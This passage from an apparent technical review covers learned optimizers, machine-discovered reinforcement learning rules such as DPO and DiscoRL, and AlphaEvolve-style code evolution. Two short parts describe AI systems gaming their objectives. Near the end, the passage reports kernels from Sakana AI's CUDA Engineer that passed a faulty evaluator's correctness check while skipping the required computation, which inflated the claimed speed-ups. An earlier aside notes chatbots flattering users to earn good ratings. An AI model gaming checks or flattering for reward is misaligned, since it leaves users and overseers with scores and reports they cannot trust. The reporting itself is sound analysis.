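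ELO raised a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.1% to 75.2% with a simple learned optimizer, and from 75.9% to 76.4% with Celo2. AdamW reached 74.0%. ELO's version of Celo2 also beat Muon on language models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues say their optimizers still generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

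Celo2 did less well in a comparison by another group. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, tested several learned optimizers on 12 small tasks. On average, VeLO did 4.5% better than Adam at its default settings, and Celo2 did 6.0% worse. Neither figure is quite fair. One of the 12 tasks was training a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, and VeLO's meta-training had included both vision transformers and CIFAR-100 images. Celo2 ran at a fixed step size of 0.001 on the image and graph tasks, although users are supposed to tune that setting and 0.001 had been too high in Moudgil and colleagues' own language-model runs.

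Choi and colleagues' optimizer beat default Adam by 5.3%, although Adam updated some of the parameters in the language models. SGD with momentum, tuned for each task, beat default Adam by 3.7%. On a larger language model, BERT-Base, the new optimizer tied with Adam at a loss of 7.41. A much smaller version of the model had reached 3.46, so probably neither optimizer trained the large one properly, and the tie is weak evidence that the method scales.

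### How much anyone has explained

Choi and colleagues' design is easier to inspect than VeLO. Its network assigns a weight to each of several averages of past gradients, some recent and some old, and the step is their weighted sum, so a person can see how much each period of training contributed. To test whether the learned weights mattered, the group replaced them with equal weights early in a run, keeping the overall scale set by the network. The average training loss rose by 16% to 17%. On a vision transformer, all three runs with equal weights broke down, while all three with learned weights finished. These results show that the weighting matters, but not why the network gives more weight to one period than another.

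Other studies explain less about how their learned optimizers work. *GradMetaNet* (2025) supplies a learned optimizer with the gradients of individual training examples, which carry information about how the loss surface curves. Its plots for a two-parameter problem show the optimizer using that information to skip unnecessary steps. Moudgil and colleagues removed parts of Celo2's recipe one at a time and measured the effect, so a designer can see which parts to keep. Metz and colleagues charted VeLO's step sizes, which differed by a factor of up to a million between blocks of weights, and listed reverse engineering as an open question.

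The 2020 analysis described successes but did not predict any failures. Maheswaranathan and colleagues hoped it would eventually help people judge when a learned optimizer could be used on a new problem, but they do not report testing any of the four on a task other than the one it was trained on. Their findings do suggest some predictions. There is no particular reason to expect a schedule meta-trained over 200 steps to suit a run of 20,000. An optimizer whose updates stop growing above a certain gradient size should make slow progress on a task where most gradients are larger than that. Both predictions would be easy to test, and a correct one would be much better evidence of understanding than a plot that resembles a familiar technique.

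People discovered VeLO's failures by running it. Its meta-training had included no runs longer than 200,000 steps, and few models even a twentieth the size of those on which it began to fall behind. Someone who knew these limits could have guessed where VeLO would have trouble without understanding its mechanism, but not how it would fail, which affects what an engineer can do about it. When VeLO made a 100-million-parameter language model diverge, the team examined the model rather than the optimizer, traced the problem to signals inside the model that kept growing, and fixed it with a little weight decay.

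Celo2 may be easier to reverse engineer. Its memory consists mainly of running averages whose decay rates people chose, so researchers don't have to recover hidden timescales from eigenvalues. No one has explained how its network, which has eight units per layer, combines those averages into a step.

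## Machine-discovered rules for reinforcement learning

Every optimizer described so far starts from a gradient, so somebody must already have chosen the loss. In reinforcement learning, choosing the loss is a large part of the problem. An agent, a program that acts in a game or other environment, gets rewards, but nobody tells it what it should have done instead, and a reward may come long after the action that earned it. The learning procedure has to work out which actions deserve credit before an optimizer has anything to do. Researchers have also used searches to find rules for doing this. They rewrote one of these rules as a two-line formula, but another, DiscoRL, is still a neural network that people have only partly explained.

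An agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Training aims for a high return, which is the total of all future rewards, with later ones usually counting for less. Most agents also learn a value function V(s), which predicts the return from situation s. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s. If the advantage is positive, the action is better than what the agent usually does there, and the learning procedure should make it more likely.

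An agent could learn its value function by playing every game to the end and recording the result, but that is slow. Most methods use bootstrapping instead, which *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes as plugging a learned value estimate into the estimate for an earlier state. The target for V(s) is then

R + γV(s′)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount slightly below one. If R is 1, γ is 0.9 and V(s′) is 10, the target is 10, and the agent can learn from it immediately. The target is partly a guess, so errors can spread from one prediction to another.

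### A learned penalty rewritten as a formula

Advantage estimates are noisy, and they describe the policy that collected the data. A policy that changes too much after one batch of experience can therefore get much worse. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular hand-designed method, limits the change. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO creates an incentive to raise r if the advantage is positive and to lower it if the advantage is negative, but removes that incentive once r has moved more than ε from 1. With ε = 0.2, PPO gives no incentive to make an action more than 20% more likely in one round of updates.

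Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, searched for a better limit. They worked within mirror learning, a mathematical framework in which each update maximises

expected advantage − drift

where the drift is a penalty for changing the policy. The drift must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero when the policy hasn't changed. If it meets these conditions, the theory guarantees that no update makes the policy worse and that the policy converges to the best possible one. PPO belongs to this family. The guarantee covers exact updates, though, while real training approximates them with samples and a few gradient steps.

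The drift in their search was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its only inputs were functions of r and A, and its structure ensured that it met the conditions. It started close to PPO's drift. They meta-trained it with evolution strategies, the method behind VeLO, on a single task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The training took two days on four graphics processors. They named the result Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO).

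Another search started from a random point and used several simulated robots. It rediscovered part of PPO: its rule removed the incentive to change the policy further at a certain ratio, but only for negative advantages. The rule performed much worse than LPO. LPO's performance is therefore probably due in large part to PPO, although the random-start search may just have needed more time.

Because the drift depends on only two quantities, Lu and colleagues could plot LPO on a single chart, with r on one axis, A on the other, and colour showing whether the rule would push the action's probability up or down. Two differences from PPO appeared consistently in drifts trained on different robots.

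PPO and LPO differ more clearly in how they treat actions that looked bad. PPO lowers the probability of such an action until r reaches 1 − ε and then stops, whereas LPO raises the probability again if r falls below that threshold. Lu and colleagues call this rollback, and suggest that it stops the agent from giving up too early on actions that only seem poor at the moment.

LPO reduced the incentive gradually for actions that looked good, instead of cutting it off at 1 + ε. It also kept the incentive small for actions with extremely high advantages, which may come from errors in the value function.

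Lu and colleagues then wrote a drift function with just these two features:

f = ReLU[ (r − 1)A − α tanh( (r − 1)A / α ) ] if A ≥ 0

f = ReLU[ A log r − β tanh( (A log r) / β ) ] if A < 0

Here α is 2 and β is 0.6. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. The method is called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO).

The slope of rA − f with respect to r measures how hard DPO pushes an action's probability upwards. For an action with an advantage of 1, the slope is 1.00 when r is 1, 0.99 when r is 1.2 and 0.79 when r is 2, whereas PPO with ε = 0.2 would stop pushing once r reached 1.2. When r is 2, the slope for an action with an advantage of 3 is only 0.54, so DPO pushes the action that looks better less strongly. For an action with an advantage of −1, DPO pushes the probability down until r falls to about 0.56, and pushes it up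 below that.

DPO matched LPO on the simulated robots, and both did better than PPO on most of them, averaged over ten runs each. The runs used settings that other people had chosen for PPO, and LPO had not been trained on any of these robots except Ant. Lu and colleagues had guessed from the chart which features mattered, and a formula containing only those features worked as well as the network, which is better evidence for their guess than the chart alone. Adding another feature from the chart, some spikes near r = 1, didn't help. The group that reverse engineered learned optimizers in 2020 had a similar success with momentum, but only for an optimizer at an early stage of its meta-training.

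The reason the two features help is less certain. Lu and colleagues' explanation is that the features keep the agent exploring. Consistent with this, the policies trained with LPO and DPO on Ant spread their choices over more actions than PPO's did. But the search ran on one implementation of PPO, and Lu and colleagues warn that the rule may partly suit details of that code.

### DiscoRL

Lu and colleagues deliberately kept their rule small enough to analyse. The 2020 search by Oh and colleagues covered both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Agents trained with the resulting rule could solve simple tasks, but up to 2022 no search this general had produced a rule that beat hand-designed methods. In 2025, several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a much larger search had done so. They call the rules it found DiscoRL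 (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025).

A DiscoRL agent is a neural network that produces a policy and several sets of predictions. Some predictions have a fixed meaning, such as the value of each action. Others, y and z, are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. The prediction y depends on the situation, and z depends on the action as well.

A second network, the meta-network, looks at a stretch of the agent's experience, including its rewards, policy and predictions. It then produces a target for the policy (π̂) and for each of the unassigned predictions (ŷ and ẑ). The agent's loss is

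L(θ) = D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + L_fixed

where θ stands for the agent's weights, D measures how far an output is from its target, and L_fixed covers the predictions with a fixed meaning. An ordinary optimizer then changes θ to reduce this loss. The learned part of the procedure therefore decides what the agent should aim for, and a hand-designed part moves it there.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless and y and z mean nothing. Meta-training improves it by means of a meta-gradient. Write η for the meta-network's weights and J for the reward that the agent earns. A small change in η alters the targets, which alters θ over the next few updates, which alters J:

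∇J(η) = (∂θ/∂η)ᵀ ∇J(θ)

Oh and colleagues calculated this backwards through 20 of each agent's updates, a small part of its training. They did so for a large population of agents that shared one meta-network, each playing in its own environment. Stopping at 20 updates saves memory and avoids unstable gradients, but it introduces a bias, because a change in the rule gets no direct credit for benefits that appear later.

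### Atari games and held-out environments

The search that produced the Disco57 rule ran on 57 Atari video games and used 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, or about 90 core-months. VeLO took roughly 4,000 TPU-months, although the chips and workloads differ. *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the method on a much smaller scale, notes that Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps of each game, or 34.2 billion in total. A search of this kind needs fast simulators because no human player or robot could supply that much experience.

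Disco57 scored 13.86 on the same 57 games, averaged after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A score of zero matches random play, and a score of one matches a human player. Earlier hand-designed rules scored lower, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the paper. The test used new agents but the same games as the search, so the score shows that the search worked but is little evidence of how the rule would perform on other tasks.

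For that, Oh and colleagues used environments that had played no part in the search:

- ProcGen, a set of games whose levels a program generates
- DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds
- Crafter, a survival game
- NetHack, a complicated dungeon game
- Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes

"Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" reports that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used to discover it, whereas VeLO had worked less well on larger models and longer training runs.

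Disco103 came from a larger search that added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the Atari games, for 103 environments in all. The search used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, nearly twice as much computing as the earlier search. Performance improved, but only Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban remained as held-out tests.

The choice of environments made a large difference. When Oh and colleagues ran the same method on simple grid worlds, like those in their 2020 work, it produced a rule that performed poorly on Atari. Using a simple proxy task to save compute may therefore be counterproductive in this kind of search, because the task lacks difficulties the rule will have to handle later. DiscoRL's strength also depends on a collection of games that people put together for other purposes, so anyone who wants a rule for a different kind of problem would first have to find or build suitable environments.

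### What the predictions contain

Nobody had given the predictions y and z a meaning, so Oh and colleagues tried to find out what they had come to represent. They first plotted the predictions while agents played Atari games. The values often spiked shortly before a large reward or a change in the policy, which suggested that they were related to upcoming events.

The discovered predictions, y and z, carried information that the policy and the value function lacked, mostly about events a moderate time ahead. The researchers tested this by training small neural networks to forecast future events from different parts of the agent's output. The networks forecast large rewards, and how spread out the policy would become, better from y and z than from the policy or the value function.

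The researchers then tested for bootstrapping by altering the agent's predictions at later steps and measuring how much the target for an earlier prediction changed. The target did change, so DiscoRL built its prediction targets partly from later predictions, as hand-designed methods do for the value function. Agents also did worse when the researchers stopped the rule from bootstrapping y and z or from using them at all.

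This last test is the most informative because it shows that the predictions contribute to learning and don't just accompany it. The bootstrapping is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the meta-network receives the agent's later predictions as inputs when it sets the earlier targets. Still, nobody programmed it to use those predictions for bootstrapping.

Most of the rule remains unexplained. The forecasting test could detect only quantities that somebody had thought to test for, such as future rewards, so y and z may contain others. The experiments also describe what goes into the targets, but not how the meta-network calculates them. Someone who had read the whole analysis might still have to run DiscoRL to find out what it would do to an agent after an unusual sequence of rewards, whereas they could use a calculator to work out what DPO would do.

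### What the search could not have found

DiscoRL's designers left the meaning of the predictions open but fixed much else. They decided that an agent should have a policy and a value function, that the rule should set targets, and that an ordinary optimizer should move the agent toward them. A commentary published with the paper in *Nature* described this choice of search space as the main conceptual advance. The space was large enough to contain new rules and smooth enough for gradient-based search to find them. But it excluded fundamentally different ideas about reinforcement learning, and people would need new insights to widen it.

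The commentary also expressed doubt that a meta-gradient could produce endless innovation. A meta-gradient improves a single rule in small steps, each of which has to help immediately, whereas a community of researchers tries many unrelated ideas, including some that work badly for years before they succeed. Language models that write code might explore more like such a community, and so might evolution, if it could be made computationally efficient enough.

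DiscoRL learns to maximise the reward it receives, but somebody still has to choose a reward that captures what people want. Some chatbots, for example, flatter their users because they were rewarded for good ratings, and users rate flattery highly. A better learning rule would not correct this, and might well make the chatbots better at flattery.

### Networks, formulas and code compared

DPO makes it tempting to think that researchers could let a neural network find the rule and then replace it with a formula. Goldie and colleagues tested how far this works. They took several learned rules for reinforcement learning and produced each one in up to five ways:

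- training a neural network directly
- training a second network of the same size to imitate the first
- training a half-size network to imitate the first
- fitting a formula to the first network's outputs
- asking a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose and revise a rule written as code

The imitations of LPO's drift function all performed about as well as the original network, and often slightly better on unfamiliar tasks. The language model's rules were clearly worse on the tasks used in the search but the best on unfamiliar ones. Goldie and colleagues were not surprised, because the code stayed close to PPO, which people had designed to work on many tasks.

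The result was similar for a version of the learned optimizer OPEN that keeps a memory. The language model's best rule was almost the same as Adam, its starting point, and it beat the learned network on unfamiliar tasks. However, the researchers had tuned the rule's learning rate for each environment, which they had not done for the network. Performance fell sharply when later proposals made more use of OPEN's extra inputs.

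So the readable rules did well partly because they stayed close to rules that people already knew. A language model also needed a known rule to start from. Goldie and colleagues couldn't use a language model on the 2020 rule by Oh and colleagues, because that rule's predictions have no set meaning and no published method was close enough to start from. DiscoRL's predictions have no set meaning either.

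Fitting a formula to that rule was impractical as well. It has 19 inputs, so a formula covering 20 steps of experience would need 380 variables, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the size of the formula. This was not a problem for DPO, because LPO had only two underlying inputs and no memory. DiscoRL's unassigned predictions alone contain hundreds of numbers, so this method is unlikely to reduce it to a short formula.

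Goldie and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the 2020 rule. On average, these copies did better than the original in simplified Atari games, although the results varied widely. Training the copies required no extra experience in the environments, but they are no easier to understand than the original. The researchers ran each search only once, so another run could change some of the rankings.

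Stronger language models can write rules that differ more from the standard ones. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus to evolve complete update rules as code. The instructions prohibited several standard mechanisms, including bootstrapping. The evaluator trained each candidate five times on each of five control tasks, and one generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors.

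The best rule, CG-FPD, learns a model of how the environment responds, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the policy to imitate the plans. After tuning, it beat PPO, a hand-designed method, on four of the ten test tasks, tied on two and did worse on four. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot that was not part of the search, it scored 248 and PPO scored 95. On Walker2d, a walking robot, it scored 1,604, while PPO scored 3,163 and SAC, another hand-designed method, scored 4,595. These figures come from the best point in each training run, and agents often got worse afterwards.

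When Sygkounas and colleagues put bootstrapping back into CG-FPD, its peak scores fell on three tasks (from 241 to 195 on a lunar landing game, for example), but results varied less between runs. DiscoRL's search settled on bootstrapping without instructions to do so, and its agents did worse without it, whereas CG-FPD reached higher peaks without it. Bootstrapping is evidently not necessary for every good rule, though the tasks here were small. A person can also follow what CG-FPD does, since Sygkounas and colleagues describe it as a new combination of existing mechanisms rather than a fundamentally new kind of update.

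### DiscoRL with a partner that also learns

Teamwork is a good test of DiscoRL outside its original conditions because a human or artificial partner may change its behavior as the player improves, while the rules of an Atari game stay the same. Google DeepMind released Disco103 as open-source software, so other researchers could run that test. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO that people designed for teams. Others have searched for multi-agent rules directly, including with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to evolve code.

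Luo and Li started with three simple games in which agents chase, avoid or cover targets. They ran eight pairs of training runs on each game, and Disco103 had a lower average score than MAPPO in all 24 pairs. They also tried nine combinations of settings on two other tasks. Disco103's results hardly changed, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain its lower scores.

In a navigation task, two agents had to reach their goals at the same time. Disco103 was far behind MAPPO after 131,000 steps but slightly ahead after a million, with a return of 1.83 against 1.74. Luo and Li call this a reversal, but that is doubtful because one of their two statistical tests did not clearly separate the results (p = 0.053). MAPPO's teams also completed the task in 94.5% of attempts, compared with 67.7% for Disco103's. The return gives partial credit for getting close, so MAPPO is the better choice when both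 agents must arrive.

Another task had two agents flying in formation, with the one in front sheltering the other from the wind. Luo and Li varied where the partner's training data came from. In one version, the partner learned from the flights the two agents made together. In the other, it learned just as much, but from a separate copy of the environment. The change made almost no difference to MAPPO, whose average score over training was 0.46 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. Disco103's score fell from 0.31 to −0.44. The tests on Atari and the other single-player environments could not have revealed this sensitivity.

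Disco103's best-looking results come from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup in a cramped kitchen. Luo and Li trained pairs of agents, then tested one agent from each pair with ten unfamiliar partners. The table gives average scores for soup deliveries. The scores before training are calculated from the final scores and the changes they report.

| | MAPPO | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| With its training partner | 18.5 | 2.8 |
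| With unfamiliar partners, before training | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| With unfamiliar partners, after training | 3.0 | 10.0 |

After training, Disco103's agents did more than three times as well with unfamiliar partners as MAPPO's. Luo and Li attribute this to the greater flexibility of Disco103's agents. MAPPO's pairs had settled into fixed routes around the kitchen, and when its agents worked with new partners, they spent 28% of the time colliding with or blocking each other, compared with 13% for Disco103's.

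The middle row of the table suggests that slow learning, rather than flexibility, explains Disco103's better result with unfamiliar partners. Under both rules, agents worked worse with strangers after training than before it. Some of these strangers could cook well alone, and an untrained agent mostly did not interfere. Disco103's agents declined less, but they had also learned much less about making soup, as their score with their own partners shows. A rule that barely changed the agent would have done even better in the last row. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare agents that do equally well with their own partners.

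In Atari games, DiscoRL's unassigned predictions had carried useful information about upcoming events. Luo and Li found that in the team tasks these predictions stayed almost uniform throughout training, so they contained very little information. They blame the partner, whose constant changes make the future hard to predict. However, their runs lasted at most about a million steps, so the predictions may not have had time to become useful. There is also a problem with the measurement, because they report an entropy (a measure of how spread out a prediction is) of 8.485 nats for a prediction with 600 categories, where the maximum is about 6.4.

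When Luo and Li removed even these nearly empty predictions from the loss, the agents' policies narrowed to fewer actions early in training. In this setting, y and z seem mainly to have slowed that narrowing, a role that the analysis of Atari games had not identified.

Finally, Luo and Li tried to forecast how well a trained agent would work with new partners. They slightly disturbed the agent's behaviour early in training, measured how this affected the agent in turn through its partner's learning, and added the measurement to a forecast based on early scores. Adding it did not make the forecast more accurate on new runs of either of the two tasks.

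## Code evolved by language models

In the experiments by Goldie, Sygkounas and their colleagues, language models wrote reinforcement learning rules as code that people could read. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does the same for almost any program that a computer can score. One of the programs it found helps run Google's data centres, and another learns to play small versions of poker. But readable code doesn't guarantee a trustworthy score. Two similar systems, both involving the Japanese company Sakana AI, got high scores in ways their designers hadn't intended.

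### The AlphaEvolve loop

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. The system then repeats four steps, as Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025):

1. It picks a program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with other good programs, their scores and any background from the user.
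2. A language model suggests an edit.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The edited program goes into the database, where later prompts can draw on it.

The database keeps a varied collection of programs as well as the top scorers, so that the search doesn't narrow to one idea too early. The system first runs each candidate on tests that need little computation, and runs the more demanding tests only if it does well. A user who wants simple programs can have a language model grade each one's simplicity and add the grade to its scores.

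A language model can change many lines of a program at once and draw on many published algorithms, whereas the search behind Lion changed one statement at a time at random. A few thousand suggestions are often enough, though FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system with smaller language models, used millions. Letting the model build on earlier results also helps. When Novikov and colleagues gave it the same starting program every time instead, it did worse on both problems they tried.

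*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the language model's edits to mutations and the evaluator to natural selection. The process can work even if the model makes many bad suggestions, because the evaluator rejects them, but nothing in the process corrects a bad evaluator.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, has to choose a machine for every incoming job. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processors, it can't take another job and the processors sit idle. Engineers wanted a rule that left less capacity stranded in this way. They started an early version of AlphaEvolve from the rule already in use, and scored candidates in a simulator based on past records of jobs and machines. The search found

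score = −( c + m + m/c + c/m )

where c is the number of processors the job needs divided by the number free on the machine, and m is the same ratio for memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score, although it also considers other objectives. For a job that needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory, the formula gives these scores:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
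| 40 processors, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 8 processors, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 |
| 5 processors, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | −4.6 |

The last two terms of the formula are easy to explain. Their sum is smallest when c and m are equal, so they favour machines on which the job would take the same share of processors and memory. What remains free is then as well balanced as before. On the machine in the bottom row, the job would leave one processor and 48 GB of memory free, and few other jobs could use all that memory with only one processor.

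It is harder to see why the first two terms help. They steer jobs towards emptier machines, so a perfect fit, which strands nothing, scores worse than a machine with ten times as much free capacity. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads but don't explain this preference. Borg's other objectives may compensate for it. The variable names in the published code don't explain it either. There, c and m are called "residuals", which suggests the resources a job would leave free, but the ratios measure the share it would use.

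The team tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It beat the existing rule, so they introduced it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements there matched the simulator's results, with the rule recovering 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year when the company announced the system.

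Borg first determines which machines can run a job, and the rule only ranks those machines. A bad ranking would waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that is unable to run it.

Google could also have used deep reinforcement learning, which would have made the rule a neural network. Novikov and colleagues write that the code performed better and offered "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment", which they call essential for such an important system. Anyone who reads the formula can see, for example, that it would divide by zero if a job requested no memory, and can add a line to handle that case. With a neural network, engineers might discover such a case only after a job went to the wrong place.

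This is the clearest case so far of engineers requiring an algorithm to be readable. They didn't have to sacrifice performance, because the readable rule was also the better one. If a neural network had recovered, say, 1.5% of Google's capacity, choosing the readable rule would have meant giving up a lot of hardware, and Google has published nothing that suggests which it would have chosen.

### AlphaEvolve since 2025

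AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model that writes its edits, by finding a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This made one important operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The team collected real examples of the matrix sizes and kept half for testing. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, and anyone can check the scheme by algebra.

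*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the system had become a core part of Google's infrastructure by May 2026. It reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to remove from a cache, work that had taken people months. It also improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). One customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

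Google engineers now use AlphaEvolve regularly to design the company's TPU chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says one circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of chips. The scheduling rule was praised for nearly the opposite quality, but it can't be checked the way a circuit can. An arithmetic circuit has a right answer for every input, so designers can check a strange one against the original. AlphaEvolve's first TPU change, which removed some unnecessary bits, had to pass such a check. Nobody knows the right machine for each job, so it helps a lot if people can see what a scheduling rule is doing.

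*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Many details became clear only after they had seen early results. A report that AlphaEvolve solved a problem in two days may therefore leave out a lot of work on the evaluator.

### A learning algorithm for poker

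In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for better ways to learn games with hidden information, such as poker. They started from a version of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program repeatedly plays against itself. At each decision, it calculates how much better each action would have done than its current strategy, which is called the action's regret. It adds up these regrets and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. If three actions have totals of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them 75%, 25% and 0% of the time. The strategy can keep shifting, so the final strategy is an average over many iterations.

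AlphaEvolve could rewrite how the program accumulates regret, how it turns regret into a strategy and how it averages the strategies. The evaluator ran each candidate for 1,000 iterations on four small games and measured exploitability, which is how much players could gain, on average, by switching to the best reply. A score of zero means that no player can gain by switching, which is called a Nash equilibrium. The games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, so chance did not affect the scores.

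The search produced Volatility-Adaptive Discounted CFR, or VAD-CFR. Li and colleagues compared it with seven hand-designed versions of CFR on 18 games, 14 of which were not used in the search. VAD-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the games and ranked in the top three on the rest.

The evolved program makes several changes to ordinary CFR:

- It forgets negative regrets much faster than positive ones.
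- It uses the latest regret as a prediction of the next one, and favours the best actions more strongly.
- It leaves the first 500 iterations out of the average.
- It increases new positive regrets by 10%.
- It tracks how large recent regrets have been, which it calls volatility, and adjusts the other calculations accordingly.

Li and colleagues say that searches of this kind can find "non-intuitive mechanisms", and the volatility tracking that gave VAD-CFR its name is hard to follow. One passage of the code decides how much each iteration counts towards the average. If the largest regret at some decision, around iteration 1,000, is 1 instead of close to 0, one line makes that iteration count about 178 times as much, the next halves its weight, and another raises it by 22%. In this example, a calm iteration counts about a hundred times less, though a reader might expect it to count more because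 the line that halves the weight calculates a "stability factor". The comments describe each line accurately, but they don't explain why anyone would want this combination.

Reading the code also exposes a weakness in VAD-CFR, its dependence on the scale of payoffs. Making every payoff in a game ten times as large would leave the best strategies the same, but VAD-CFR would behave differently because it measures volatility against a fixed maximum regret of 2 and never lets a total fall below −20. Some of the programs AutoML-Zero evolved depended on similar coincidences of scale.

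### What the ablations explained

Li and colleagues removed parts of VAD-CFR one at a time. The table converts their results into the number of times higher exploitability became.

| Part removed | Games used in the search | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility tracking | 7 | 1.07 |
| Increase in positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Prediction of the next regret | 11 million | 8 |
| Faster forgetting of negative regrets | 16,000 | 12 |
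| 500-iteration delay | 180,000 | 100 |

The enormous figures in the middle column are less dramatic than they look because each is an average over only two games, and VAD-CFR had probably come close to solving those games exactly. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The contrast between the columns is more useful because it shows that volatility tracking made a sevenfold difference on the games used in the search and almost none on the others. Although people could read every line of the volatility-tracking code, they had to test it on held-out games to find out that it barely mattered.

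The researchers then wrote a simpler algorithm, WOP-CFR, that keeps only the last three parts in the table. Let R be an action's accumulated regret, r its latest regret and t the iteration number. The update is

R_t = d R_{t−1} + r_t

and the probability of choosing the action next time is proportional to

max( 0, d R_t + r_t / (1 + t/100) )^1.5

The fraction of old regret that the program keeps is

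d = t^β / (t^β + 1)

where β is 1.5 for positive regrets and −0.1 for negative ones. The program ignores the first 500 iterations and then gives each strategy a weight of t² in the average. It has no constants tied to the size of the payoffs, so changing the stakes would not affect it.

The simpler algorithm was typically about 24% less exploitable than VAD-CFR on held-out games and six times as exploitable on the games used in the search. But Li and colleagues had used results from the held-out games to see which parts could be removed, so those games were no longer a fully independent test. The small improvement may partly come from choosing the parts this way, but the discarded parts clearly weren't needed.

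It is less clear from the ablations why the three remaining parts work. Li and colleagues say the delay keeps erratic early strategies out of the average, which is plausible. With β at −0.1, the discount factor d for negative regrets falls only from 0.50 to 0.33 over 1,000 iterations, although they describe it as a mathematical extreme that falls rapidly to zero. Old negative regrets do fade quickly, because the program applies d at every iteration. But the evolved setting is a modest change from DCFR, a hand-designed version that normally sets β to 0 and so keeps exactly half of these regrets each time.

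Another problem with the delay is that it was tested with only one length of run. Every run, including those on the held-out games, lasted 1,000 iterations, and the delay takes up exactly half of that. A user who stopped after 500 iterations would have no average strategy, and someone who ran the program for 100,000 might want a much longer delay. Li and colleagues offer no proof that the algorithm converges, and they report only one run of the search.

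Li and colleagues found even more unnecessary code in SHOR-PSRO, a second algorithm from AlphaEvolve that learns games by building up a collection of strategies. Removing its method of blending two kinds of strategy raised exploitability by only 17% on the games used in the search and lowered it slightly on the others. The language model may tend to over-engineer. They conclude that systems like AlphaEvolve are most useful for proposing ideas, which people can then test and simplify.

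### The AI CUDA Engineer's speed-ups

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system for speeding up kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. A language model translated each operation from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, into CUDA, the lower-level language for Nvidia's processors. An evolutionary loop then searched for faster versions. An evaluator was supposed to check that each kernel gave the same answer as PyTorch and to time it. Sakana AI claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

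Outsiders tried to verify the speed-ups and couldn't. One of them, a Twitter user who examined some of the published kernels, noticed that a fault in the evaluator had let several kernels avoid the correctness check, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). An incorrect kernel can be extremely fast because it can skip the computation it is meant to perform. Sakana AI confirmed the fault within days, said it had found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks, and apologised.

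The company's researchers later published a corrected study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which they tested their system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark behind the original claims. The average speed-up was 3.13 times on all the tasks but only 1.49 times without the faulty ones. Some of the faulty tasks compared kernels with inefficient PyTorch code, and others tested them too narrowly to catch wrong answers. The remaining gain is useful but far smaller than the company first claimed.

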